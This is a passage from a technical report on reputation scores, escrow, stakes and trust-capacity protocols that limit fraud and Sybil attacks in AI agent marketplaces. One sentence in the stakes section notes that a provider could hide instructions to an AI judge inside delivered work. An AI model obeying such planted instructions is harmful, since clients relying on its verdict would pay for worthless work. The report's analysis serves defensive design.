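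A personalised score is useful only if the importer can learn about strangers from firms it knows. In *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, Seuken and Parkes (2011) examined whether this is possible without rewarding Sybils. They studied networks whose members work for each other without payment, such as file-sharing networks. A member's score rises when it does work and falls when it receives work. A Sybil with a good score is therefore valuable in itself, because its owner can receive work until the score is used up and then make another Sybil.

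One such system, BarterCast, scored each member by the maximum flow of work from that member to the person deciding, minus the flow in the other direction. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) showed that members could raise their scores by claiming work they had never done. Its remedy, Drop-Edge, ignores every report by a member competing for the current job. If 50 members out of 100,000 are competing, this discards less than 0.05% of the information on average. A marketplace could copy the rule by ignoring what text-extraction providers say about each other when it ranks them for an invoice job.

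Drop-Edge does not stop an attacker that vouches for its Sybils and lets them do the competing. Seuken and Parkes's 2011 theorem says that every scoring rule is open to such an attack if it meets four conditions:

- Adding an inactive member changes nobody's score.
- Renaming members, other than the one deciding, only moves the scores to the new names.
- A single good report from a known member can raise a stranger's score.
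- Nobody can improve its own score or lower a competitor's by making a false report.

The proof substitutes a Sybil for an honest stranger. Suppose the importer knows M, and M truthfully reports that a stranger has worked for M. The importer then does some work for the stranger. If M instead falsely makes the same report about a Sybil, the graph is identical apart from the names, so the importer has to work for the Sybil too. Seuken and Parkes concluded that the attacker gets this work without doing any in return.

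Stannat and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The importer listens to M only because M has already done real work for it, and the proof doesn't subtract that work from the attacker's gain. Once the work is counted, the theorem shows only that the attack can bring some gain, which may be small compared with the work. Stannat and colleagues write that the original authors agreed.

The stronger conclusion holds under the extra condition that adding Sybils does not lower the scores of earlier ones. M then does a fixed amount of work, and each further Sybil brings in as much as the last, so the attacker's profit has no limit. Maximum flow meets this condition, as in the example where M's 50 Sybils each had a score of 5. Stannat and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, the total gain stays finite if parallel Sybils have to share trust and trust shrinks along a chain.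 MeritRank's decay rules follow this approach.

Seuken and Parkes had meanwhile revised the theorem themselves in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), which counts the attacker's initial work against its profit and distinguishes two strengths of vouching. Under the strong form, a trusted member can vouch for any number of strangers and the buyer serves them all, while the weak form only guarantees that the member can vouch for at least one. Given similar background conditions, the strong form always allows unlimited profit, but the weak form does not necessarily.

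In their solution, trust is used up as it is relied on. Suppose M has done $10 of good work for the importer and then vouches for 100 Sybils, each of which takes a $5 order and delivers nothing. If the importer accepts every vouch, the attacker collects $500. If the importer deducts each order from M's $10 of credit, it stops after two Sybils. The attacker still gains $10, and by the theorem some gain of this kind is unavoidable. The importer could also lower M's own score each time, but honest firms would then lose standing by recommending anyone, so they would have a reason not to.

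### Anduin's three ratings

Vouching requires reports, and buyers on open registries rarely write any that others can check. *Anduin*, built by Ramji and colleagues at Circle, avoids this problem by relying on payments alone. Circle issues USDC, so it has an interest in showing that USDC payments are useful for ranking providers. Bazaar, an earlier system by Post, Shah and Mislove, also calculated maximum flow over past sales, but Anduin uses it to rank providers.

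Anduin connects the importer to an unfamiliar provider through a route of three steps:

1. The importer has paid a known provider, such as a translation service.
2. Another buyer has paid the same translation service. Ramji and colleagues call this buyer a co-user.
3. The co-user has also paid a text-extraction provider that the importer has never used, which makes that provider a candidate.

Anduin ignores longer routes. A provider that no co-user has paid gets no rating.

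Ramji and colleagues illustrate their ratings with one known provider and two co-users. The importer has paid the translation service $4. The larger co-user has paid the translation service and the candidate $8 each, and the smaller one has paid them $1 each.

**The flow rating** is the maximum flow from the importer to the candidate. The co-users could pass on a total of $9, but only $4 can leave the importer, so the rating is 4.

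**The sum rating** gives each co-user its own copy of the importer's $4. Anduin first compares what the importer and the co-user have paid each known provider, takes the smaller amount, and adds these up. It then limits the result to what the co-user has paid the candidate:

sum rating = total over co-users of min(overlap with the importer, payments to the candidate)

The larger co-user contributes min(4, 8) = 4 and the smaller one min(1, 1) = 1, so the rating is 5.

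**The amplified rating** also copies the $4 once for each co-user, but pools the copies. Two co-users have paid both the translation service and the candidate, so the importer's link grows to 2 × $4 = $8. The maximum flow is 8, because the larger co-user can use capacity that the smaller one leaves unused.

The flow rating is the strictest because no provider can score more than the importer's total spending with its known providers. This cap also makes good candidates hard to tell apart. In Ramji and colleagues' test, the rating produced ties between candidates for 78% of buyers.

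### Why a forged rating costs money

Ramji and colleagues prove that if an attacker pays m dollars to providers it does not own, none of the three ratings for the attacker's own provider can exceed m. They make two assumptions:

- The attacker owns none of the importer's known providers.
- No honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider.

Every route to the attacker's provider must then include a payment from one of the attacker's buyers to a known provider. These payments form a cut and total at most m. Amplification enlarges only the importer's own links, which lie outside this cut. Under the sum rating, each false buyer adds at most what it has paid the known providers, so together they add at most m.

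In the example, an attacker needs an amplified rating above 8 to beat the honest candidate. Three Sybils could reach 8.10 by each paying the translation service $2.70 and then paying the attacker's provider the same amount, at a total cost of $8.10 plus fees. A thousand Sybils would have to spend just as much between them. Under collaborative filtering, a common method that counts how many similar customers a provider has, three Sybils making tiny payments would beat the two honest co-users for less than a cent in fees.

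The limit is tight, because an attacker can always reach a sum or amplified rating of m by spending m on enough Sybils. Taking first place therefore costs roughly the rating of the best honest candidate. If a buyer's co-users have spent only a few dollars, an attacker can rank first for about that much. One payment to a popular translation service also counts with every buyer that uses it, so an attacker doesn't have to pay separately for each victim.

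### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues calculated the ratings from 90 days of x402 payments up to 21 June 2026, and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, 3,656 paid anyone in that period, and 813 paid a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. Buyers had 381 candidates on average, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

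| Ranking method | True next provider ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Total spending by co-users | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow rating | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

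The percentages for Anduin's ratings weight each link by dollars paid plus a fee of 1.7 cents per payment, which Ramji and colleagues also use for the attack costs. The amplified rating and collaborative filtering are about equally accurate, differing by three or four buyers, but the amplified rating costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting payments makes first place very expensive only because the leading provider had received millions of them. A place in the top ten costs $848, and the method predicts poorly.

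The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days, but an attacker doesn't need to win all of them. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, nearly a third of the total. Ranking first for that buyer cost $291 under the amplified rating, which an attacker would recover by diverting 2.3% of the buyer's spending. Collaborative filtering gave far weaker protection, with a cost of $1.86. For the 79 largest buyers, who accounted for 91% of the spending, ranking first cost $5,490 under the amplified rating and $53 under collaborative filtering.

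The other 734 buyers had spent about $5 each, so even a cheap forgery is hardly worth aiming at one of them, though it could pay if it reached many at once. The large buyers have the most to lose and should not rely on the market-wide figure of 20%.

### When a known provider is hostile

The assumption that the attacker owns none of the importer's known providers is the easiest to break, because an attacker only has to sell the importer something. Suppose the importer once bought a two-cent page from a provider that M's owner controls. The owner creates 500 Sybils, and each pays two cents to that provider and two cents to a second provider that the owner wants to promote, so all the money stays with the owner. Under the sum and amplified ratings, the second provider scores 500 × $0.02 = $10, which beats the honest candidate's 5 or 8. The 1,000 payments cost $1 in fees at a tenth of a cent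 each, and more Sybils would raise the score further.

The flow rating resists manipulation much better, because the hostile provider can pass on no more than the two cents the importer paid it. The importer could therefore rank candidates by the amplified rating and check the top ones with the flow rating. If a candidate's flow rating is only a tiny fraction of its amplified rating, the amplified rating may depend on many buyers who are all connected to the importer through one small purchase. Honest candidates can show the same pattern, so it is a reason to look closer rather than to reject them.

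A safer default is to start routes only from providers that the importer has checked or used for some time. This leaves fewer candidates, but an attacker can no longer become a starting point by making a single two-cent sale.

### When honest buyers pay the attacker

Ramji and colleagues justify the other assumption by saying that a payment from an honest buyer reflects real service. But honest buyers also pay for work that turns out to be bad. If the larger co-user in the example pays the attacker's provider $8 and receives nothing, the attacker earns $8 without having paid any outsider, and the payment adds 4 to that provider's sum rating in the importer's list.

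An attacker can exploit this with forged ratings. The attacker might spend $291 to reach the top of one buyer's list, and that buyer's payments would then count as recommendations to everyone who shares a provider with the buyer. An attacker could also sell good work below cost for a few weeks to attract well-connected customers. The theorem limits only what Sybils can add to a rating, so it doesn't cover what deceived customers add.

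### Purchases as a sign of quality

Payments are only a rough guide to satisfaction. In the x402 data, 51.1% of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them, which could mean that the buyer needed the service only once or had a bad experience. The test has the same weakness because it checks whether a rating predicts the next purchase, not whether that purchase went well. If many agents pick providers from the same directory, a rating could predict their choices by reflecting which providers the directory makes prominent.

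Repeat business is better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues weighted links by the number of separate days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified rating ranked first the provider that the buyer actually paid next for 25.5% of buyers. An attacker can imitate payments on separate days only by waiting. The researchers could not express that wait in dollars, so they left it out of their main comparison of costs.

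Anduin also treats agents that share a wallet as one buyer. If a company's translation agent and weather agent pay from the same wallet, they look like a single buyer with an unusual mix of preferences. The 813 buyers in the test make up only 0.6% of the buyers in the window, so the results may not hold for the great majority, who paid nobody in the following month.

### Buyers and sellers with no history

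A new buyer has no known providers, and so no co-users or candidates. Its first payment gives it all three, but every recommendation then depends on its link to one provider. If that provider is hostile, its owner can forge recommendations to the buyer. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list. A new buyer could also borrow the ratings of a trading partner it knows from ordinary business, or use a global score to find its first few providers and place small orders with several of them.

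New sellers have the opposite problem. Under Anduin, the importer cannot see a provider until a co-user has paid it. Even with 90 days of payments, 9.3% of the 813 buyers next chose a provider that was not on their candidate list. With 15 days, the figure was 29.5%. A buyer could reserve a small share of low-risk orders for unrated providers, but an attacker can fill that share with Sybils, as under EigenTrust. Requiring a refundable deposit from each unrated provider would make this attack more expensive.

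### Personalised scores on a company's platform

Maximum flow is computed the same way on a company's platform, but the costs and available information differ. On a public blockchain, an attacker can look up which translation service the importer uses and have its Sybils use it too. A company can keep its customers' purchases private, so the attacker has to guess or pay many popular providers. The company can also exclude refunded orders, which would stop many deceived customers from counting as endorsements, and ignore co-users who share a bank account with the candidate.

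Attack costs from x402 do not apply to platforms with larger payments. The median payment on x402 is one cent, so honest ratings are low and cheap to beat. Under the same rule, first place would cost an attacker thousands of dollars on a platform where buyers spend that much with each provider. An operator can estimate the cost for each large customer from the rating of the best honest candidate on that customer's list, then repeat the calculation assuming that one known provider is hostile.

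Personalised scores are harder to dispute than global ones. A seller may rank third for one buyer and fortieth for another, and the operator cannot fully explain the difference without revealing what those buyers have bought. Buyers also cannot recalculate a score that depends on other customers' private orders. On a public blockchain, a buyer can download the payments and calculate its own scores, but anyone else can calculate that buyer's scores too.

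## Capping what a false reputation can cost

Even a well-designed score can be wrong, so buyers also need to limit how much they lose when they trust the wrong seller. For the importer, the loss could be $100 in prepaid fees or $40,000 sent to the wrong bank account.

### When each safeguard deters fraud

Suppose a seller with a false reputation takes a $2,000 job and delivers worthless work. Five safeguards can make this unprofitable, each under a different condition.

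| Safeguard | Fraud does not pay if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The limit × the number of deceived buyers is no more than the cost of the forgery | A forgery costs $291 and deceives one buyer, so the limit must be $291 or less |
| Escrow | The chance that the evaluator rejects bad work is at least the cost of honest work ÷ the price | Honest work would cost $1,500, so the chance must be at least 75% |
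| Stake | The stake is at least the gain ÷ the chance of forfeiture | Buyers can prove half of all frauds, so the stake must be at least $4,000 |
| Insurance | What the insurer can expect to recover from the seller, plus the seller's lost future profit, is at least the gain | The insurer recovers $2,000 half the time, so the seller must also lose $1,000 in future profit |
| Third-party evaluation | The evaluator's verdict triggers a refund or forfeiture often enough | An evaluator that catches 80% of bad work meets the escrow condition |

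A spending limit is the only one of these defenses that works even if nobody notices the fraud. Reaching the top of the largest x402 buyer's list under Anduin's amplified rating cost $291. If that buyer spends at most $200 in total on unfamiliar providers, the attacker loses at least $91, unless the same payments also mislead other buyers. A separate $200 limit for each provider would be weaker, because the attacker could put several identities on the list.

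Software that the agent cannot change has to enforce the limit. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) specifies a wallet that executes a transaction only with cryptographic proof that the transaction complies with the owner's policy. *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for regulated assets, in which the owner authorizes an agent for a limited time and a limited sum. The importer could also cap payments to any new or changed bank account at $500 until a person has confirmed the account number, which would cut the possible loss on the invoice from $40,000 to $500.

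### Escrow depends on the evaluator

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until somebody approves the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out a draft standard for doing this with a smart contract:

1. The client creates a job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. The client and provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into the contract.
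3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has not decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

The client cannot withdraw the money on its own before the deadline, so the provider can start work safely. But an honest provider goes unpaid if the evaluator is offline when the deadline passes, and the standard provides no way to appeal.

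A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread describes how the arrangement fails when one party plays two roles. A provider that secretly controls the evaluator can approve its own worthless work, and the blockchain then records a normal completed job. A client that acts as its own evaluator, which the standard allows, can reject good work and get its money back. As with ratings, the contract can compare addresses but has no way to verify who controls them.

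The operator of an agent job market reports in *Accidentally built ERC-8183* that a developer could write the contract in a weekend, but the evaluator took months. They ended up using fixed rules for some jobs, an AI coordinator for others, and a group of human signers as a fallback.

Escrow also protects only the price of the job. *ERC-8210*, another draft standard, gives the example of a $10,000 data analysis that is never delivered. The client gets the $10,000 back but may already have lost whatever depended on the analysis. Similarly, refunding a $100 text-extraction fee would not recover $40,000 sent to the wrong account.

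### Stakes have to cover every open job

A stake is money that a seller deposits and loses after a proven fault. Unlike escrow, it can exceed the price of the job. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring a stake before an agent accepts high-consequence work. The agent would forfeit it to an insurance pool or the harmed party if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Both options deter the seller equally. Paying the harmed party also compensates the buyer, but gives dishonest buyers a reason to invent complaints.

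The required stake rises quickly when fraud is hard to detect. Redoing 5% of the importer's pages would catch a single altered bank account number only 5% of the time, so the stake would have to be $40,000 ÷ 0.05, or $800,000. No provider charging two cents a page would deposit that much.

One stake also cannot back many jobs at once. A $4,000 stake is enough to deter a single $2,000 fraud if buyers can prove half of all frauds. But a seller that takes ten such jobs together and cheats on all of them gains $20,000 while still risking only $4,000. *ERC-8210* addresses this by having the provider lock collateral against a specific job.

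Evaluators need stakes too, since an evaluator who can release $2,000 to an accomplice is as tempted to cheat as the seller. One developer in the *ERC-8183* thread draws evaluators at random, weighted by stake. This stops clients from choosing themselves as evaluators, but a seller that controls a tenth of the total stake would still judge its own work about one time in ten. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI judges need protection from manipulation. A provider could, for instance, hide instructions to the judge in the text it delivers.

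### Insurance can create a new fraud

*Agentic Risk Standard (ARS)* (2026) combines several of these safeguards. It holds the provider's fee in escrow until an evaluation succeeds. If the agent also has to handle the client's money, for example to exchange currencies, the provider posts collateral before receiving the money, and the client can buy cover from an underwriter.

Insurance spreads losses among buyers, but it deters a seller only if the insurer can recover the money or refuse to cover that seller again. If one in a hundred $2,000 jobs fails completely, the premium has to be at least $20 per job. An attacker who controls both buyer and seller could pay that premium, send $2,000 to itself, report that the work never arrived and collect $2,000 from the insurer. The insurer therefore needs to know who controls both sides, or hold enough collateral from the seller to cover the claim.

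### A $1 minimum and a one-cent payment

Evaluation is worth buying if the fee is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

fee < share of jobs that are bad × chance of catching a bad one × loss from each

If 5% of $2,000 jobs are worthless and an evaluator catches 80% of those, the client should pay up to $80 per job for evaluation. On a one-cent job, an evaluator can save the client at most one cent, so a $1 fee is never worth paying.

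Ramji and colleagues give $1 as an example of the minimums that make evaluators unsuitable for x402 payments. The figure probably comes from a test deployment whose developer set a minimum job budget of one USDC, as described in the *ERC-8183* thread. The standard does not require this minimum, which applies to the job's budget rather than the evaluator's fee. But a one-cent job could not use that deployment.

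The developer had good reason to set a minimum. At a fee of 0.5%, of which the evaluator kept four fifths, a $5 job earned the evaluator two cents, while the network fee for submitting a verdict was between one and five cents. The developer later switched to a fixed fee. According to the *ERC-8183* thread, this fee is capped only at the job's budget, so on a tiny job it could consume the provider's entire payment.

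Random checks make evaluation cheaper. If each evaluation costs $1 and a buyer checks one job in a thousand, the average cost is a tenth of a cent per job. A provider that would gain one cent from each bad job needs a stake of $0.01 ÷ 0.001, or $10, to meet the stake condition. Random checks work only if the evaluator can recognise bad work and the provider cannot tell which jobs will be checked.

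### Bazaar reserves trust for each open transaction

A buyer can also limit losses without a deposit by basing the amount it trusts each seller with on that seller's past business. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applies this idea to online marketplaces. It compares the price of a purchase with the maximum flow from buyer to seller through the network of past transactions, and treats the purchase as risky if the price is higher.

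In the earlier example, the maximum flow from the importer to M was $5, so a $5 order would pass. If the marketplace checked each order separately, ten $5 orders would all pass, and M could take $50. Bazaar prevents this by reserving capacity along the path while a transaction is open. The first $5 order uses all the capacity to M, so a second has to wait. If the buyer reports fraud, Bazaar permanently removes the reserved capacity.

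### AgentValve step by step

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues adapted this idea to open agent markets with AgentValve, a protocol that has no marketplace operator. A smart contract records each agent's trust in another as a capacity, measured in the payment currency, and divides it into available and reserved parts. The initial capacity comes from trusted seeds, which Zhang and colleagues call trust roots.

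1. **Route search.** A program outside the blockchain, called a pathfinder, looks for paths from buyer to seller that can together carry the full payment. Anyone can run one, and the contract does not rely on its answer.
2. **Checking.** The contract confirms that the paths exist, that none is too long, that the amounts add up, and that every link has enough available capacity. If any check fails, nothing changes.
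3. **Reservation and payment.** In a single transaction, the contract reserves capacity on every link of the route and sends the money to the seller. Two payments therefore cannot use the same capacity, even if they arrive together.
4. **Feedback.** The buyer reports whether the work was good, and the contract releases or removes the reserved capacity.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last step with a payment of 5 from agent E to agent C. E has no direct link to C, so the payment relies on E's trust in B and B's trust in C. The contract reserves 5 on each link, and C receives the money at once.

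| E's feedback | Links from E to B and from B to C | Direct link from E to C |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The 5 becomes available again | Gains 5 |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | The 5 becomes available again | No change |
| Negative | Each link permanently loses 5 | No change |

After positive feedback, E can pay C up to 5 directly. After negative feedback, C can receive less money through B, whoever is paying, but E does not get its money back. B also loses some of E's trust, although B only connected E to C. C can also leave feedback on E, but this can only reduce C's trust in E, so sellers cannot create capacity by praising their customers.

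A new seller has no incoming links. It can pay a non-refundable fee to add the same amount of capacity from a trust root, up to the budget the root has set. An attacker who wants $10 of capacity for each of fifty Sybil identities would have to pay $500.

### Why the loss stays within 20

Suppose only two links join the honest part of the market to an attacker's part, each with a capacity of 10. Every payment from an honest buyer to the attacker must reserve capacity on one or both links. If a buyer pays the attacker 12, the two links have 8 left between them, and the contract rejects a further payment of 9. So honest buyers together can have at most 20 at risk at once.

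Even if the attacker adds 10,000 identities with links of 1,000 to each other, every payment still has to cross the same two links. This is the minimum-cut argument from personalised scores, applied to money instead of ratings. By contrast, if a score let buyers risk 20 on each well-rated identity, 10,000 identities would put 200,000 at risk.

The cap applies to open payments and those the contract could still accept at any given moment, not to losses over time. If buyers complain about every fraud, the capacity of the two links falls to zero and the attacker can take no more than 20, unless it gains new capacity. If buyers notice nothing before the feedback deadline, the capacity returns and the attacker can take another 20. For example, a changed bank account number might go unnoticed for a month, and with a one-week deadline the attacker could collect about 80 in that time. A longer deadline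 gives buyers more time to notice fraud but also ties up the capacity behind honest payments for longer.

### False complaints that use up honest capacity

A malicious buyer can use the feedback rule to harm honest sellers. It buys through a chain of honest firms, receives good work and leaves a negative report. That report permanently removes capacity from every link in the chain.

AgentValve limits this attack in two ways. The attacker can enter the honest part of the graph only over links it created earlier by paying honest sellers and leaving positive feedback. Each path can have at most H links, and at least one of these is the attacker's own link into the honest part, so a complaint can damage at most H − 1 honest links. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total damage is at most H − 1 times what the attacker has paid honest sellers.

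With H = 4, the attacker might first pay the customs broker $5 and leave positive feedback, which creates a $5 link to the broker. It then buys $5 of work over this path:

attacker → broker → carrier → warehouse → translation service

After a false complaint, the three links between honest firms each lose $5, or $15 in total. This is three times the $5 the attacker paid to get in. Counting its payment to the translation service, the attacker spent $10 with honest firms, so it did $1.50 of damage per dollar.

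The attacker does better by replacing the translation service with an accomplice. The path then has only two links between honest firms, and they lose $10, but the attacker keeps the second payment. The damage is $2 for each dollar paid to honest firms. Zhang and colleagues derive the same tighter limit, H − 2, for paths of this length. To repeat the attack, the buyer must make another real purchase to create a new link, because the complaint also uses up the buyer's own link.

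These ratios measure the attacker's payments, which can exceed its losses. The attacker may have needed the work it bought, and if a seller refunds a purchase, the capacity that purchase created remains.

Some links also matter much more than others. On a graph built from real Ethereum payments, removing the most central link disconnected 11.8% of connected buyer–seller pairs, while removing a random link disconnected 0.3% on average. An attacker can keep a link blocked by reserving it, leaving no feedback until the deadline, and then reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest shorter paths and limits on simultaneous requests, but have not solved this problem.

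### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues built their main test graph from payments that owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum made to each other between 29 January and 2 August 2026. The graph had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. They assumed that every past payment came from a satisfied buyer, which probably overstates how much trust the market had.

The researchers marked five parts of the graph as hostile and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each. The amount at risk did not change, but under two global scores used for comparison, it grew in proportion to the number of identities. The researchers had defined those scores to grow this way, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the proof.

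Admitting a payment over one direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21, depending on Ethereum's fee level. A path of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56 at the same fee levels. The buyer's feedback is a separate transaction that adds about $0.01 to $0.07. Direct links should be common, since 87% of the payments in the data went to a seller the buyer had already paid.

The more serious problem was refused payments. The researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each, with different limits on the routes.

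| Most links per path | Most paths per payment | Payments refused | Limit on damage from false complaints (H − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 87% | 1 times |
| 4 | 4 | 70% | 3 times |
| 6 | 4 | 59% | 5 times |
| 10 | 8 | 50% | 9 times |

Longer paths let more honest buyers through, but false complaints can then damage more links. Even with no limits on the route, 44% of the payments would have failed because the graph did not have enough capacity.

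The true refusal rate for new trading partners could be much higher, because the test used only pairs already connected by some path, which make up less than 2% of all possible pairs in the graph. But smaller payments would need less capacity. In a simulated market with 8,192 agents and six links from each, the refusal rate was 15% with the limits of six links and four paths, and zero when the limits were raised to ten links and eight paths. AgentValve therefore seems better suited to a busy market than to ERC-8004 as it was in mid-2026. If AgentValve refuses a payment, the buyer can still pay the seller directly, but without the cap.

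### Dishonest roots, patient sellers and small payments

The proofs assume that every trust root is honest. The contract lets a new buyer with no capacity of its own make its first payment through a root, relying on the root's link to the seller. A dishonest root could strengthen its links to accomplices by paying them and approving their work, which would cost it little more than fees. Newcomers who relied on that root would then have no effective cap on their losses. The root could also use its initial capacity to leave false complaints without first buying anything from an honest seller. Trust roots therefore need to be chosen as carefully as EigenTrust's seeds.

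AgentValve also cannot stop a seller that behaves well for months and then cheats. Suppose a seller completes 500 jobs at $4 each, and every buyer is satisfied. It earns $2,000 in sales and the same amount of incoming capacity. It can then accept $2,000 in new orders at once and deliver nothing. If its profit margin was 25%, the fraud brings in four times the profit from all its honest work. The cap still helps, because a seller that wants to steal $40,000 first has to earn or buy that much capacity. Capacity in AgentValve does not expire. A 90-day expiry would limit the seller to the capacity it had earned in the previous 90 days, but would also make honest sellers rebuild their links.

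Fees are too high to protect most agent payments separately. An admission cost of 4 to 21 cents is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. Prepaying $5 for 500 one-cent requests would reduce that cost to 0.8% to 4.2% of the purchase, but the buyer would then risk all $5 on the seller. For payments this small, a spending limit is usually the better choice.

A company that runs a marketplace can avoid most of these costs by keeping the record of capacity in its own database, which is the setting Post and colleagues had in mind. It can also check complaints against its delivery records before acting on them, and hold the buyer's money until the feedback arrives so that a valid complaint leads to a refund as well as a loss of capacity. The refusal rates from Ethereum do not apply here, because they depend on how many customers and sellers have already traded with each other. The company can estimate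 its own rate by replaying last month's orders and counting how many honest ones the rule would have blocked.

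## Detecting Sybil groups and collusion

Spending limits and escrow reduce what a buyer can lose to a seller with a false reputation, but the false ratings stay in the graph and keep misleading other buyers. To discount or remove these ratings, an operator has to work out which accounts wrote them, using evidence from how accounts connect to each other and how they behave.

### Random walks from an honest starting point

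Structural methods model the graph as two regions, one of honest participants and one of the attacker's Sybil identities. The attacker can create any number of links within the Sybil region, but a link between the two regions, called an attack edge, requires an honest participant's cooperation. The methods therefore assume that there are few attack edges, in which case a random walk from a known honest participant will rarely enter the Sybil region.

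*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) describes two protocols that use this idea to decide whether to accept a stranger. In SybilGuard, each participant fixes in advance which link a walk will leave by for each link it could arrive on. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. A participant accepts a stranger if their walks meet. When a thousand Sybils send walks over one attack edge, the walks merge into a single path and differ only in where they stop. SybilGuard registers one identity per distinct walk, so the length of the walks limits how many of those Sybils it accepts.

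SybilLimit uses many short random walks instead. Each participant records the last link of every walk and accepts a stranger if their lists share a link. If the honest region has a million links and each side records 1,000 of them at random, the lists have a 63% chance of sharing a link. With 3,000 links each, a match is almost certain. A Sybil's walks mostly end among other Sybils, where an honest participant's walks seldom go.

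In a simulated network of a million honest members, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 Sybils per attack edge, while SybilLimit accepted about 10. An attacker would need about 500 attack edges under SybilGuard, and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit, for its Sybils to outnumber honest members. SybilLimit's bound on Sybils accepted per attack edge grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest members.

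The bound holds only if attack edges are scarce compared with honest members and the honest region is "fast mixing", meaning that a short walk can end almost anywhere in it. Even then, the guarantee covers nearly all honest participants but not every one, because some are right beside an attack edge.

### SybilRank and its test on Tuenti

A company that can see its whole graph doesn't need each participant to run its own test. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for such companies. It works in four steps:

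1. The operator divides a fixed amount of trust among accounts it knows to be honest.
2. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its neighbours.
3. The calculation stops after a small number of rounds, which grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts.
4. The operator divides each account's trust by its number of links and inspects the accounts with the lowest results.

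EigenTrust also passes trust along links, but it keeps returning some of it to the seeds and runs until the scores settle. SybilRank has to stop early because, if it ran until the trust settled, every account would have the same amount per link and the ranking would be useless.

Suppose honest accounts have 10,000 link ends in total, Sybils have 1,000, and ten attack edges join the two regions. If trust spreads evenly within each region, about 0.1% of the honest region's trust leaks out per round. After ten rounds, honest accounts have about ten times as much trust per link as Sybils. With 200 attack edges, 2% leaks out per round, and after ten rounds honest accounts have only about 10% more trust per link than Sybils.

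Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on an August 2011 snapshot of Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Staff inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. They then sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000. Nearly all the sampled accounts in the lowest block were fake, and so were about 90% across the lowest 200,000. Higher in the ranking, the share dropped quickly to about 50% and then 10%. By comparison, only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake.

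SybilRank was therefore very good at identifying which accounts Tuenti's staff should check first. The published results don't show how many fakes it missed, because Tuenti kept that figure confidential. Fake accounts with many real friends could rank high. The researchers also left very new users out of the ranking, since a genuine newcomer has few links and looks like a Sybil.

SybilRank did less well in a later test on Tuenti, where Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, found that only 43% of the 20,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake. For their own method, the figure was 95%. It predicts which real users are likely to accept a fake's friend request, then gives those users' links less weight so that less trust passes through them to fakes. The method relies on victims' behaviour because attackers have little control over it, whereas they can disguise their own accounts.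 A marketplace could similarly give less weight to links from buyers who try any cheap new seller.

### Evidence against the two-region picture

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compares SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods. It finds that all four rank accounts by how well connected they are to a trusted starting point. In effect, the methods detect the community around that point and treat every account outside it as suspect.

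To test how community structure affects detection, the researchers rearranged the links of a 512-member honest network into two increasingly separate communities, keeping the number of links constant. Each time, they attached a group of 256 Sybils through 40 links. As the communities separated, the accuracy of all four methods fell almost to chance. Across eight real networks, accuracy also tended to be lower where community structure was stronger, with a correlation of −0.81.

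This is a serious problem for a market that spans countries and trades. Honest sellers far from the starting point, who score close to zero under EigenTrust, may look just like a Sybil region here. Cao and colleagues reduce the problem by placing seeds in every large community, but the operator then has to know someone trustworthy in each one.

Measurements of real Sybils also cast doubt on the assumption that attack edges are scarce. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied about 660,000 accounts that the Chinese social network Renren had banned. At least 70% had no link to another Sybil. The largest connected group had 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to normal users. Most links between Sybils seem to have been accidental. The attackers' software looked for popular users to befriend, and some of those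 were Sybils.

In *SoK*, a survey of these defences, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) simulated the Renren pattern on a Facebook graph. They measured how often each method ranked a random honest account above a random Sybil, where random ranking would score 50%. SybilLimit scored 45%, SybilGuard 44%, and the survey's own preferred method 37%.

Renren's Sybils were mostly spammers, who must befriend real users to have an audience. A fake reviewer needs a link only to the seller it promotes, so Sybils that post ratings may cluster more than Renren's did. The forty wallets that praised one provider would be easy to isolate if they did nothing else. But their owner can add links to honest participants, which may cost almost nothing in a marketplace.

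### Links that cost a fraction of a cent

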